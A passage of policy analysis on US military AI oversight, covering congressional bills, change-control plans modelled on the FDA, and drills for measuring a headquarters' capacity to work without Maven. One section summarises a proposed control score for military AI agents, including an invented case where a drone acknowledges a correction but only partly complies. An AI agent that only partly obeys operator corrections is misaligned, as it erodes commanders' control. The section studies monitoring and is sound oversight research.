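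The ratings have other weaknesses. One of the two authors, who has experience in defence acquisition, made all the judgements, so it is unknown whether another expert would agree. "Partial" covers a wide range, from nearly adequate to nearly useless. The study ends with the planning phase and can't show what offices do when an update arrives. Lugo and Davis distinguish programmes that an office develops and maintains from software that the Pentagon buys as a commercial platform. Maven is closer to the second kind, so more decisions about its updates may depend on the contract. Still, the claim that no document or review checks human oversight rests on published rules, so others can easily verify it.

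As a remedy, Lugo and Davis propose a separate route for AI within the pathway. An office using it would have to state in advance what would trigger monitoring, retraining, a return to an earlier version or a new authorisation. Their five concerns do not include whether staff could work without the program, but this could naturally be added to the list of triggers. Officials may soon have a reason to revise the pathway, because Section 802 of the U.S. Senate's draft defence act, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit certain funds until the department reports on how it applies the pathway and revises its approach.

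### The Senate's provisions for fiscal 2027

Congress passes a defence authorization act nearly every year, and both chambers put rules on military AI into their drafts for fiscal 2027. The main Senate text largely follows a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee accepted. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee also urged the Defense Department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

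Section 1647, the central provision, would introduce several requirements. Just Security describes it as a framework for autonomous weapons and for military AI used in targeting.

- Commanders and operators must be able to supervise the system's use of force, intervene in it and stop it.
- The department must sort systems into two tiers according to the risk to its own personnel and to civilians, with a required level of human judgement for each tier.
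- Officials must review a system's design, then review the system again before it enters service and update its legal review.
- Testers must try it in realistic conditions, and operators must learn to question and override its output.
- A central repository must collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

"Military AI used in targeting" seems to include decision support, which would be a major improvement on the 2023 directive. The details fit a headquarters program less well. For example, software that produces a ranked list does not itself use force, so nobody can stop it from doing so. The Arms Control Association also reports that the text would codify the directive's senior review, which applies only to weapons. The department could probably include Maven in the reviews if it wanted to, but it might also find grounds to exclude it.

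It is also unclear how section 1647 would treat updates. The two reviews come before a system enters service. If the act wrote the directive's rule on variants into law along with the rest of the senior review, a substantially different algorithm would need a new senior review. The tiers would help only if officials moved a program to the stricter tier when its use changed in the way Maven's did.

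The repository could provide useful evidence about reliance on AI. If an officer noticed a school on an approved target list minutes before a strike, a record of that near miss might show that three people had accepted the software's entry without opening the imagery. But the repository would not capture a gradual loss of skill, because no one would report that as an incident.

Congress would require the testing office, which can barely do its existing work, to confirm that systems work as intended against an enemy that adapts. The office has already lost about half its staff, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

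Section 1653 is simpler and would require regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable chain of command, whatever AI a weapon contains. This requirement would settle who is to blame for a bad strike. It would not limit dependence on AI, because a commander can be fully accountable for a headquarters that can't function without its software.

The Senate draft also takes over three prohibitions from a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, on AI in nuclear launch decisions, on some domestic surveillance and on autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement. Slotkin's bill would have let the secretary waive the prohibition on autonomous weapons if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators, but the Senate draft dropped the waiver. In any rule about dependence, such a test would become easier to pass as people lost practice and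 their error rate rose. A fair comparison would use people who still do the task regularly, or results recorded before the software was introduced.

### The House's provisions

Two sections of the House draft come from Representative Sara Jacobs. Section 1502 would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Like the Senate's repository, it would collect reports of failures but not of changes in how staff work.

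Section 1524 would probably affect decision-support software more than any other provision in either draft. It would order the department to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. That wording clearly covers software that ranks targets. The new policy would have to cover testing, training, human intervention and record-keeping, and set different limits for different categories of system.

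If officials decide what a program is "intended" for when they buy it, they will miss later changes of use like Maven's. A rule based on what a program does, or what its users do with it, would be safer.

Section 1524 also leaves the details to the Pentagon. The department could require a new review whenever a program takes over a task from analysts, or it could ask offices to consider whether an update is significant. A later secretary could rewrite the department's rules unless Congress specified a minimum. Just Security calls the House draft less prescriptive than the Senate's. The best bill would combine the House's scope with the Senate's reviews and add a rule about updates, which neither draft clearly contains.

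### Senator Schiff's bill

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), a separate bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026, has exceptions that exclude decision support, even though the bill seems to cover it.

1. Section 3 applies to systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage" targets or courses of action. That sounds like Maven.
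2. The same sentence limits this to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Section 10 then excludes systems that are not weapons, as well as those whose sole purpose is to identify possible targets.
3. Section 4 requires an advance review by senior officials. A modified version needs a new one if its algorithms, mission, environment or targets "materially differ" from those of the approved system.
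4. But section 4 also exempts semi-autonomous weapons that can't operate autonomously.

The ranking update therefore does not trigger the review in a headquarters, because the program is not a weapon. Nor does it trigger the review in a missile launcher, because a person still chooses the target. Much of this closely follows the 2023 directive, including its list of exclusions. Turning the directive into a statute would keep a future secretary from rewriting it, but would also make its gaps harder to close.

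Other parts of the bill would go further by requiring the secretary to monitor semi-autonomous weapons continuously and identify changes in their design or surroundings that call for new tests or a new legal review. The bill would also allow, but not require, testers to examine whether operators have enough time to use their judgement and can reject recommendations. This would come close to measuring reliance.

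The reporting rules are broader than the review because they are not limited to weapons. Twice a year, the secretary would have to send Congress after-action reports on significant operational uses of any AI in the department and on how well human oversight worked. A report on a campaign like the one in Iran would therefore have to cover Maven, and legislators could then ask how many of its recommendations people rejected.

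The bill would also give the secretary about a year from enactment to review weapons already in use, and he would have to immediately stop using any he could not certify. This would be drastic for a force that depended on such a weapon, and it would give the secretary a strong reason to certify almost everything. The text also seems inconsistent, because the secretary must stop using an uncertified system but also submit any justification for continuing to use it. A deadline with a temporary, public exemption would be easier to enforce and more honest.

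### Where the bills stand

None of these provisions is law yet. The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. *Defense Readout* (2026), a 17 November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the full Senate failed to open debate on 14 July, when supporters got 50 of the 60 votes they needed. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212.

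Staff from the two committees have since been negotiating a compromise, and as of December no final text seems to be public. Senator Tim Kaine, a senior member of the Senate committee, expects the act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December, though Congress could extend it again. If the act has not become law by 3 January 2027, both drafts expire and the committees start over.

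Expiry would not necessarily end the AI provisions. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind section 1647, is in line to chair the Senate committee. Greenberg Traurig mentions disputes over a new command for autonomous systems and over share buybacks by defence companies, but not over the AI rules. The rules may be uncontroversial, or contractors may just care more about the other subjects.

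The table shows how each rule and proposal would treat the ranking update. The entries for the two drafts are provisional because negotiators can still change their wording.

| Rule or proposal | Covers headquarters decision support? | What it requires after a change | Would it catch the ranking update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, unless the software is part of a weapon | New senior review if an autonomous weapon differs substantially, and retesting | No |
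| Legal weapons review | Depends on the state | New review if the function changes, on the Red Cross view | In a few states |
| Software Acquisition Pathway | Yes | No set threshold for changes to a model | Probably not |
| Senate section 1647 | Apparently, if used in targeting | Unclear once the system is in service | Possibly |
| Senate section 1653 | Only as part of a weapon | Nothing specific | No |
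| House section 1502 | Yes | Reports of incidents and vulnerabilities | Only if something goes wrong |
| House section 1524 | Yes | Whatever the department's new policy specifies | Possibly |
| Schiff's bill, S. 4697 | Mostly in its reports to Congress | New review if the system materially differs, with wide exemptions | Not by review, but a report might mention it |

The WARP Act, a separate proposal about AI's effects on military personnel, comes closer to addressing dependence on AI than any of these, but it calls for a study and does not set conditions that would trigger a review.

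### Change plans for medical devices

Under most of these rules, engineers have built an update before anyone has to decide whether it is important enough to review. By then the supplier wants to release it and users may be waiting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a way to make part of this decision earlier.

A company that sells AI for reading X-rays can often improve it by training it on more images. A significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA, which is slow if the company retrains its model several times a year. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance describes three parts of such a plan.

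1. A description of the changes. The company lists the specific modifications it expects to make, such as training the model on images from another brand of scanner.
2. A protocol for making them. It states which data the company will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results count as a pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. An assessment of their impact. The company explains the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and how its tests keep the risks under control.

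If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release a listed change without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the new version passes. The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan, and the company can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

A similar plan for a targeting program might let the supplier retrain its vehicle recognition, as long as the new version found at least 90 per cent of the military vehicles in a secret government image set and misidentified no more than 2 per cent of the civilian ones. The supplier could also make the map load faster without a review, but would need one to rank targets, add a new source of intelligence or show fewer items by default. The plan could also limit users' behaviour, as with the 14-minute threshold for checking a target in the earlier example.

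Under such a plan, the ranking column would need a review because it is not on the list, even if nobody noticed that it was important. This reverses the usual practice, in which an update goes ahead unless somebody objects. Routine improvements could still reach users within 30 days, so the plan need not conflict with Hegseth's goal.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The FDA neither makes nor uses the devices it reviews, and a company can't legally sell a device that needs the agency's approval until it gets it. The Pentagon, by contrast, would be approving plans for software it has chosen, paid for and come to rely on. If the Pentagon's AI office approved the plans, that office would have the same conflict of interest as the assessment team it leads. A standing review body could play the FDA's role for military AI, but only if it had comparable power to withhold approval.

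War also changes faster than medicine. An enemy will change its camouflage once it understands what a program detects, whereas a tumour does not adapt to a hospital's software. A plan written in peacetime would soon leave out changes that crews urgently needed. The military would need an emergency procedure, but officials might come to use it for every change. One safeguard would be to let an emergency update expire after 30 days unless reviewers approved it.

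Software's answers are also harder to check in war than in medicine. A laboratory can often examine a tissue sample to confirm whether the software was right about a tumour, but after a strike destroys a building, the force may never learn who was inside. A test on stored images would therefore be a less reliable guide to how a targeting program performs in use.

Large language models are probably the hardest case for change plans, which work best when a company can name each modification and test its effect separately. A new version of Claude or Grok may behave differently in thousands of ways that its developer did not individually choose. A strict plan would send every new version to review, ruling out fast replacement, while one that allowed "general improvements" would permit nearly anything. The department could apply strict plans to the parts of a platform that propose, rank or check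 targets, and accept looser ones for summarising documents. It would then have to watch for staff who began using the summaries to choose targets.

A change plan binds the company that makes the software, but officers can find a new use for the software without any update. The plan would need to limit uses as well as modifications, and someone would have to inspect headquarters to check whether staff followed it.

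The FDA's plans mainly cover the device's performance. If AI did cause the decline in the Polish colonoscopy study, the software could have passed every test in a change plan while the doctors got worse. A plan for targeting software would also need to set a minimum standard for the staff. For example, the supplier could release listed changes without review only while headquarters staff could still vet 30 targets a day by hand. If they managed only 25 in a drill, every further update would need a review until they could vet 30 again.

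## Assessing the balance of human and AI capacity in a force

A rule that blocks updates when a staff can no longer vet 30 targets a day by hand works only if somebody reliably measures how many the staff can vet. A force-balance assessment would measure this at each headquarters that uses AI. No defence ministry or researcher seems to use the term in this sense, and writers on strategy use "balance of forces" to mean the relative strength of two armies. The assessment is a proposal, but it draws on several existing military practices.

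A ministry assessing this balance has to ask separately how much of its work a force could still do if it lost its AI, and how the force would then compare with a rival. It can answer the first question by running drills in its own headquarters, but for the second it also needs intelligence about the rival. A force can do badly on the first measure and well on the second, since one that keeps 10 per cent of a very large output may still be ahead of an enemy that keeps 60 per cent of a small one.

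### What 20 people could do without Maven

The closest thing to public data on fallback capacity is the claim that about 20 soldiers with Maven matched a cell of 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. The study gives no output figures for either cell, so outsiders cannot check the comparison, although CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and many others have repeated it.

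Suppose that output without AI is proportional to the number of trained staff, and that 2,000 people without AI would match the output of 20 using Maven. If Maven failed, the 20 people could produce 1 per cent of that output. A corps that kept 200 trained people could produce 10 per cent, and one that wanted 30 per cent would need 600.

This assumes that every person adds the same amount, knows the older method and still has the equipment for it. There are several reasons to doubt that.

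- The two headcounts may cover different things. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which could include people who only sent it intelligence. The 20 soldiers, for their part, had help from at least 21 software companies. If only 500 of the 2,000 did the work that the 20 do now, the 20 would keep 4 per cent.
- Much of the old work was fetching data. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it, CSIS reports. If an outage removed the AI but left all the data on one screen, 20 people could do as much analysis as about 667 did before, a third of the old cell. Cukor was speaking loosely about a system he helped to create, so a third is probably too high.
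- Big cells waste effort on coordination. If output grew only with the square root of the number of staff, 20 people would keep 10 per cent.
- Very small cells can stop working altogether. Twenty people on two shifts leave ten at a time, and if none of the ten can read radar imagery, some targets will get no check at all. The older method also used eight or nine separate systems, which may no longer exist.

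The 1 per cent is therefore a starting point, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about a third. It depends heavily on which systems fail. CSIS reports an unnamed official's claim that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, the software that recognises objects in images. If both numbers were right and the gains multiplied, a staff that lost only its language model would keep 20 per cent of its speed, while one that lost both systems would keep 2 per cent.

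### A possible method

An assessment could have six steps.

1. List the functions. "Targeting" is too broad to measure, so assessors would split it into tasks such as building a list of candidates, verifying each one, estimating civilian harm and choosing a weapon. War planners, and not the headquarters itself, would set how much of each task the force needs and how quickly.
2. Record who or what performs each task. A person may do it, a person may approve what software has done, or software may do it alone. Assessors would also count the people who have done the task by hand in the past year.
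3. Switch the AI off in an exercise. The first drill would remove the language model, the second would also remove object recognition and ranking, and the third would remove the whole platform, including the map. The staff should not know the dates in advance.
4. Measure output and errors. Assessors would use past cases with known answers and plant mistakes in them, such as a school listed as a barracks. The same staff would work through a similar set with the AI on. Only work of the normal standard would count. A staff that clears 60 targets by hand but misses twice as many planted errors as usual has not kept 60 per cent of its output.
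5. Time the recovery. Output will probably be lowest in the first hours and rise as people remember or relearn the method. At least a few headquarters would need a drill long enough to show this.
6. Count independent suppliers at each layer of the system. Emil Michael said in 2026 that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI models, CSIS reports. It has since signed up several, but Maven's users reach any language model through Palantir's software. The number that matters is the smallest at any layer, which here is one.

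The supplier count should stay separate from fallback capacity, which the replacement of Claude did not test.

The table gives invented results for a headquarters that has to process 100 targets a day.

| Task | Targets per day with AI | Without AI, day 1 | Without AI, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the list | 120 | 15 | 40 |
| Verify each target | 105 | 30 | 45 |
| Estimate civilian harm | 110 | 25 | 60 |
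| Choose a weapon | 130 | 70 | 90 |

Every target has to go through all four tasks, so the slowest one sets the limit. Fallback capacity is 15 per cent on the first day and 40 per cent on the tenth. An average of the four tasks would give 35 per cent for the first day, more than twice the actual capacity. The commander can also use the breakdown to see where more people are needed. Adding a few who can build a list by hand would raise capacity at once, but adding more who can choose weapons would not.

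Errors are harder to measure than output because a drill contains few of them. If a staff catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. A ministry would have to pool many drills to tell whether people check better with the AI or without it.

### Practices to build on

Armed forces already jam satellite navigation in some of their own exercises to make crews find their way by other means. The US Naval Academy largely stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015. Navigation is easier to test than targeting because an umpire can compare a crew's estimate with its true position. In targeting, the true answer is often unknown, so the drill needs old cases and planted errors.

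Readiness reports are a second model. American units regularly rate their people, their equipment, its condition and their training, and the overall rating is normally the lowest of the four. Fallback capacity could become a fifth rating. At present, a headquarters with all its people, working software and a good training record could get the top rating even if it could do nothing during an outage. However, commanders largely rate their own units, which is a reason to bring in outside assessors.

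The Pentagon also has workforce-mix rules, which sort jobs by whether they need a service member or a civil servant or could go to a contractor. The department keeps an inventory of posts sorted this way, which assessors could use for the first two steps. But the categories cover only work done by people, so when software takes over a task and the post disappears, the task would tend to drop out of the inventory too. Assessors would need to add a category for work that software does and record how many people did it before.

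Existing proposals for rating military AI mostly assess the system itself. Browne and Bailey would require a new system to pass five gates: alignment with the commander's intent, confidence based on tests, governance, good data and human readiness. The governance gate includes a fallback or "kill switch" in case the AI misbehaves, and human readiness means that users understand the tool and have procedures for it. A system could pass all five gates even as its users forgot how to work without it.

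The Pentagon's operational test office is the obvious organisation to run the drills, but it has too few people. Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), found that after the staff cuts the remaining employees took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A standing review body could run the drills instead if it had its own assessors and access to classified networks.

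### The WARP Act's study of skills

A bill now in Congress would require part of this assessment. The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), or WARP Act, which Democrat Mark Kelly and Republican Tom Cotton introduced on 4 June, would require the defense secretary to study how AI affects essential military skills. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* gives the bill's purpose as protecting human skills that AI cannot replace. Just Security considers its provisions on operators' competence the most robust among the bills senators introduced this year.

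Researchers would have to measure people's performance before they start using AI, during routine use and after its removal, and record how long they take to return to their original level. The secretary would also have to identify the jobs most at risk, compare regular AI users with people who do the same work without it, and judge whether training prepares people for "degraded-mode operations". The bill defines these as operations in which AI is unavailable, only partly working, compromised or under attack. It explicitly includes decision-support tools.

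This design is much better than that of most published studies of skill loss, which did not test soldiers and rarely had a comparison group. But researchers can no longer test current Maven users "prior to" use. They would need new recruits or units without accounts, and both become harder to find as the platform spreads.

The deadlines are also odd. The study need not start until 1 August 2027, but the first report is due a year after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the department could have as little as four months of work to report. The long-term findings would follow at the end of 2029, three years after passage. At the pace of Hegseth's 30-day goal, users could go through about 36 model updates in that time.

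A larger limitation is that the bill mainly covers skills, but fallback capacity also depends on staff numbers. A good result in the study could therefore reassure Congress about a headquarters that has lost nearly all its capacity to staff cuts. The bill requests recommendations on readiness metrics, and output per headquarters would be a natural addition to these. It sets no minimum and does not require anyone to slow down after a bad result. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee, and it is unclear whether the compromise defence act will include the study.

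### A score for control

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a number that commanders could watch during an operation. The Control Quality Score applies to military AI agents and runs from 0 (no control) to 1. It is the lowest of six measurements:

- how closely the agent's reading of an instruction matches what the operator meant;
- how much the agent's behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the change the operator intended;
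- how far the agent's confidence in its main assessments differs from the operator's;
- how much remains of a budget for actions that nobody can undo;
- how recently the agent and the operator confirmed that they had the same picture;
- what fraction of a group of agents still responds and behaves consistently.

The mission continues normally above 0.8. Below that, supervision increases in stages. The agents may take only reversible actions below 0.6, and they stop acting autonomously below 0.2.

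Sahoo illustrates the score with eight imaginary surveillance drones. An enemy feeds them false sensor data, and the score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the false target, but one drone acknowledges the order and shifts only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from it. The score falls to 0.58, low enough to trigger restrictions on all eight drones. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs, and the score recovers to 0.86.

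Nobody seems to have tested the score on a real system. The numbers in the scenario are invented, and Sahoo acknowledges that the six measurements need calibration with real data. Some would be very hard to take. For example, the first requires a number for the distance between two meanings, and the third requires an operator to keep stating a level of confidence during a mission. An enemy could also deliberately lower the score to make the agents restrict themselves.

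Even a perfect version would not measure dependence, because an agent that obeys every correction could score 0.95 in a headquarters where nobody can do the work without it. Two of Sahoo's ideas are still useful here. The first is to take the lowest value, which prevents a strong result from hiding a weak one, as in the table of tasks above. The second is to send agents small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders, to see whether they comply. Planted errors test human staff in the same way.

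### Comparison with a rival

The Pentagon has long compared forces through net assessment, which RSIS (2025) describes as comparative analysis of the United States and its adversaries. The Office of Net Assessment dates from 1973. Krepinevich writes in *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* that its task was to give the defense secretary independent judgements of the competition with the Soviet Union, including trends and each side's advantages. The office had about a dozen staff and some $20 million a year for research (CNAS, 2025).

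On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, its civilian staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assesment* (2025). In a statement printed by Small Wars Journal, the Pentagon's spokesman said there would be a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities. RSIS thinks the motive was at least partly political. That October the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. Its budget is now smaller, and there is no public sign that it studies dependence on AI.

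Another official has since received a similar task. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth made Michael the department's only chief technology officer, responsible for advising him on whether the United States is gaining a technological advantage. Michael also leads the offices that develop and deploy AI, including the one that runs Maven, so he would find it awkward to report that fast adoption had made the force fragile.

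An invented example shows what an independent office could add. Force A processes 500 targets a day with AI and 50 without, so it keeps 10 per cent of its capacity if it loses AI. Force B processes 200 with AI and 120 without, so it keeps 60 per cent.

| | B's AI works | B's AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| A's AI works | A 500, B 200 | A 500, B 120 |
| A's AI fails | A 50, B 200 | A 50, B 120 |

Force A can process 2.5 times as many targets as Force B when both systems work, but B can process 2.4 times as many as A when both fail. B would therefore gain from an attack that disabled both forces' networks. A's planners would miss this if they compared the forces only when both systems work. To match B when both systems fail, A would need to process 120 targets a day by hand, a fallback capacity of 24 per cent.

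The number of targets is a crude measure of strength, because an army defending prepared positions may need far fewer targets than its attacker. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects AI's effect on the military balance to depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) assess AI through four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. The contest over command is probably the most relevant to dependence on AI, because losing a central platform will do less damage if junior commanders can plan their own strikes.

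The rival's half of the table will also be mostly guesswork. Most governments do not seem to measure their own fallback capacity, so they are unlikely to have good figures for anyone else's. A ministry should measure its own forces first and treat the comparison as a range.

### Cheating, secrecy, cost and speed

Units will try to improve their scores. A headquarters could save its best manual analysts for the drill, or persuade planners to lower the requirement. If a staff can vet 30 targets by hand, cutting the required output from 100 to 60 raises its fallback capacity from 30 to 50 per cent, even though it can vet no more targets than before. A commander who wants more staff has an incentive to score badly. Surprise dates, outside assessors and requirements that the unit can't change would prevent the easiest tricks, and assessors could check computer logs to see whether anyone had used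 the AI. Some gaming would continue, but the prospect of a surprise drill could also make units train harder, which is what the ministry wants.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a list of the headquarters that can't function without AI would be very valuable to an enemy. Ministries already face this problem with readiness reports, which they classify and share with a few legislators. They could do the same with drill results and publish only how many headquarters held a drill and how many met the minimum. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, since anyone can already read that 20 Americans do the work of 2,000 and infer how heavily they depend on AI. A force with a high fallback capacity might want to publish it, because an enemy gains less from attacking a platform that the force can do without.

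Expanding a cell from 20 people to 200 to provide spare staff would cost $27 million a year if each trained person costs $150,000 a year. According to CSIS, the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management network in fiscal 2027, so the expansion would add a little over 1 per cent to that sum. Doing the same at ten headquarters would add about 12 per cent, and rebuilding a full cell of 2,000 at just one would cost nearly $300 million a year. A ministry could save money by training reservists, or people in other jobs who would move across in an emergency. But they would need regular practice, and they might also be needed in their own jobs then.

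The hardest objection to answer is that manual methods can be too slow. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* calls the relative speed and effectiveness of decisions the most critical capabilities for success in operations. If a missile launcher moves after 20 minutes and a manual check takes an hour, the check will finish too late, even if the staff can complete 30 such checks a day. Assessors should therefore count only work that meets the deadline, and report urgent and planned targets separately. Some tasks will then score zero however well the staff train. For those, the ministry can look for simpler software that needs no AI, plan to do without such strikes during an outage, or openly accept the dependence on AI and spend the money on protecting the system.

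A slow fallback still has value for planned strikes. The first 30 targets on a list usually matter more than the last 30, so a staff that keeps 30 per cent of its output may keep well over 30 per cent of the military benefit, if it can still tell which targets matter most. The enemy may also be working slowly. A staff that can properly verify even a few targets has an alternative to striking without checks.

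### From a measurement to a decision

A measurement will change little unless the consequences of a bad result are known in advance. The ministry would first decide what the force must be able to do in an outage. Suppose planners conclude that, to protect its own troops, a headquarters that normally verifies 100 targets a day must be able to verify at least 25 a day within three days. With a margin for measurement error, the minimum would be 30 per cent of normal output on the third day. The government could then attach a decision to each range of results.

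| Fallback capacity on day 3 | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 40% or more | Adoption continues, with a drill every six months |
| 30% to 39% | No cuts to posts that can do the work by hand, and a drill every three months |
| 20% to 29% | No new functions or users until a drill shows at least 30% |
| Below 20% | The minister restores staff, changes the war plan or signs a temporary exemption that legislators can see |

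None of these steps switches off the AI, because a headquarters that depends on it would lose most of its output, perhaps in the middle of a war. The rule should stop dependence from growing while people rebuild their capacity. Security fixes would continue throughout. The freeze on job cuts comes first because experienced analysts are harder to replace than a delayed update is to install.

The percentage can also fall while the staff's manual capacity stays the same. Suppose a headquarters can vet 30 targets a day by hand in both years, but planners impressed by the software raise the requirement from 100 to 300. Fallback capacity drops from 30 to 10 per cent. Assessors should therefore also report the absolute number, against a fixed baseline. If the staff can still vet 30, extra training is the wrong remedy, because the drop came from a change in the war plan. The minister would have to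 choose between paying for enough staff to vet about 60 more targets a day by hand, which would restore the 30 per cent, and telling the planners to stop counting on 300.
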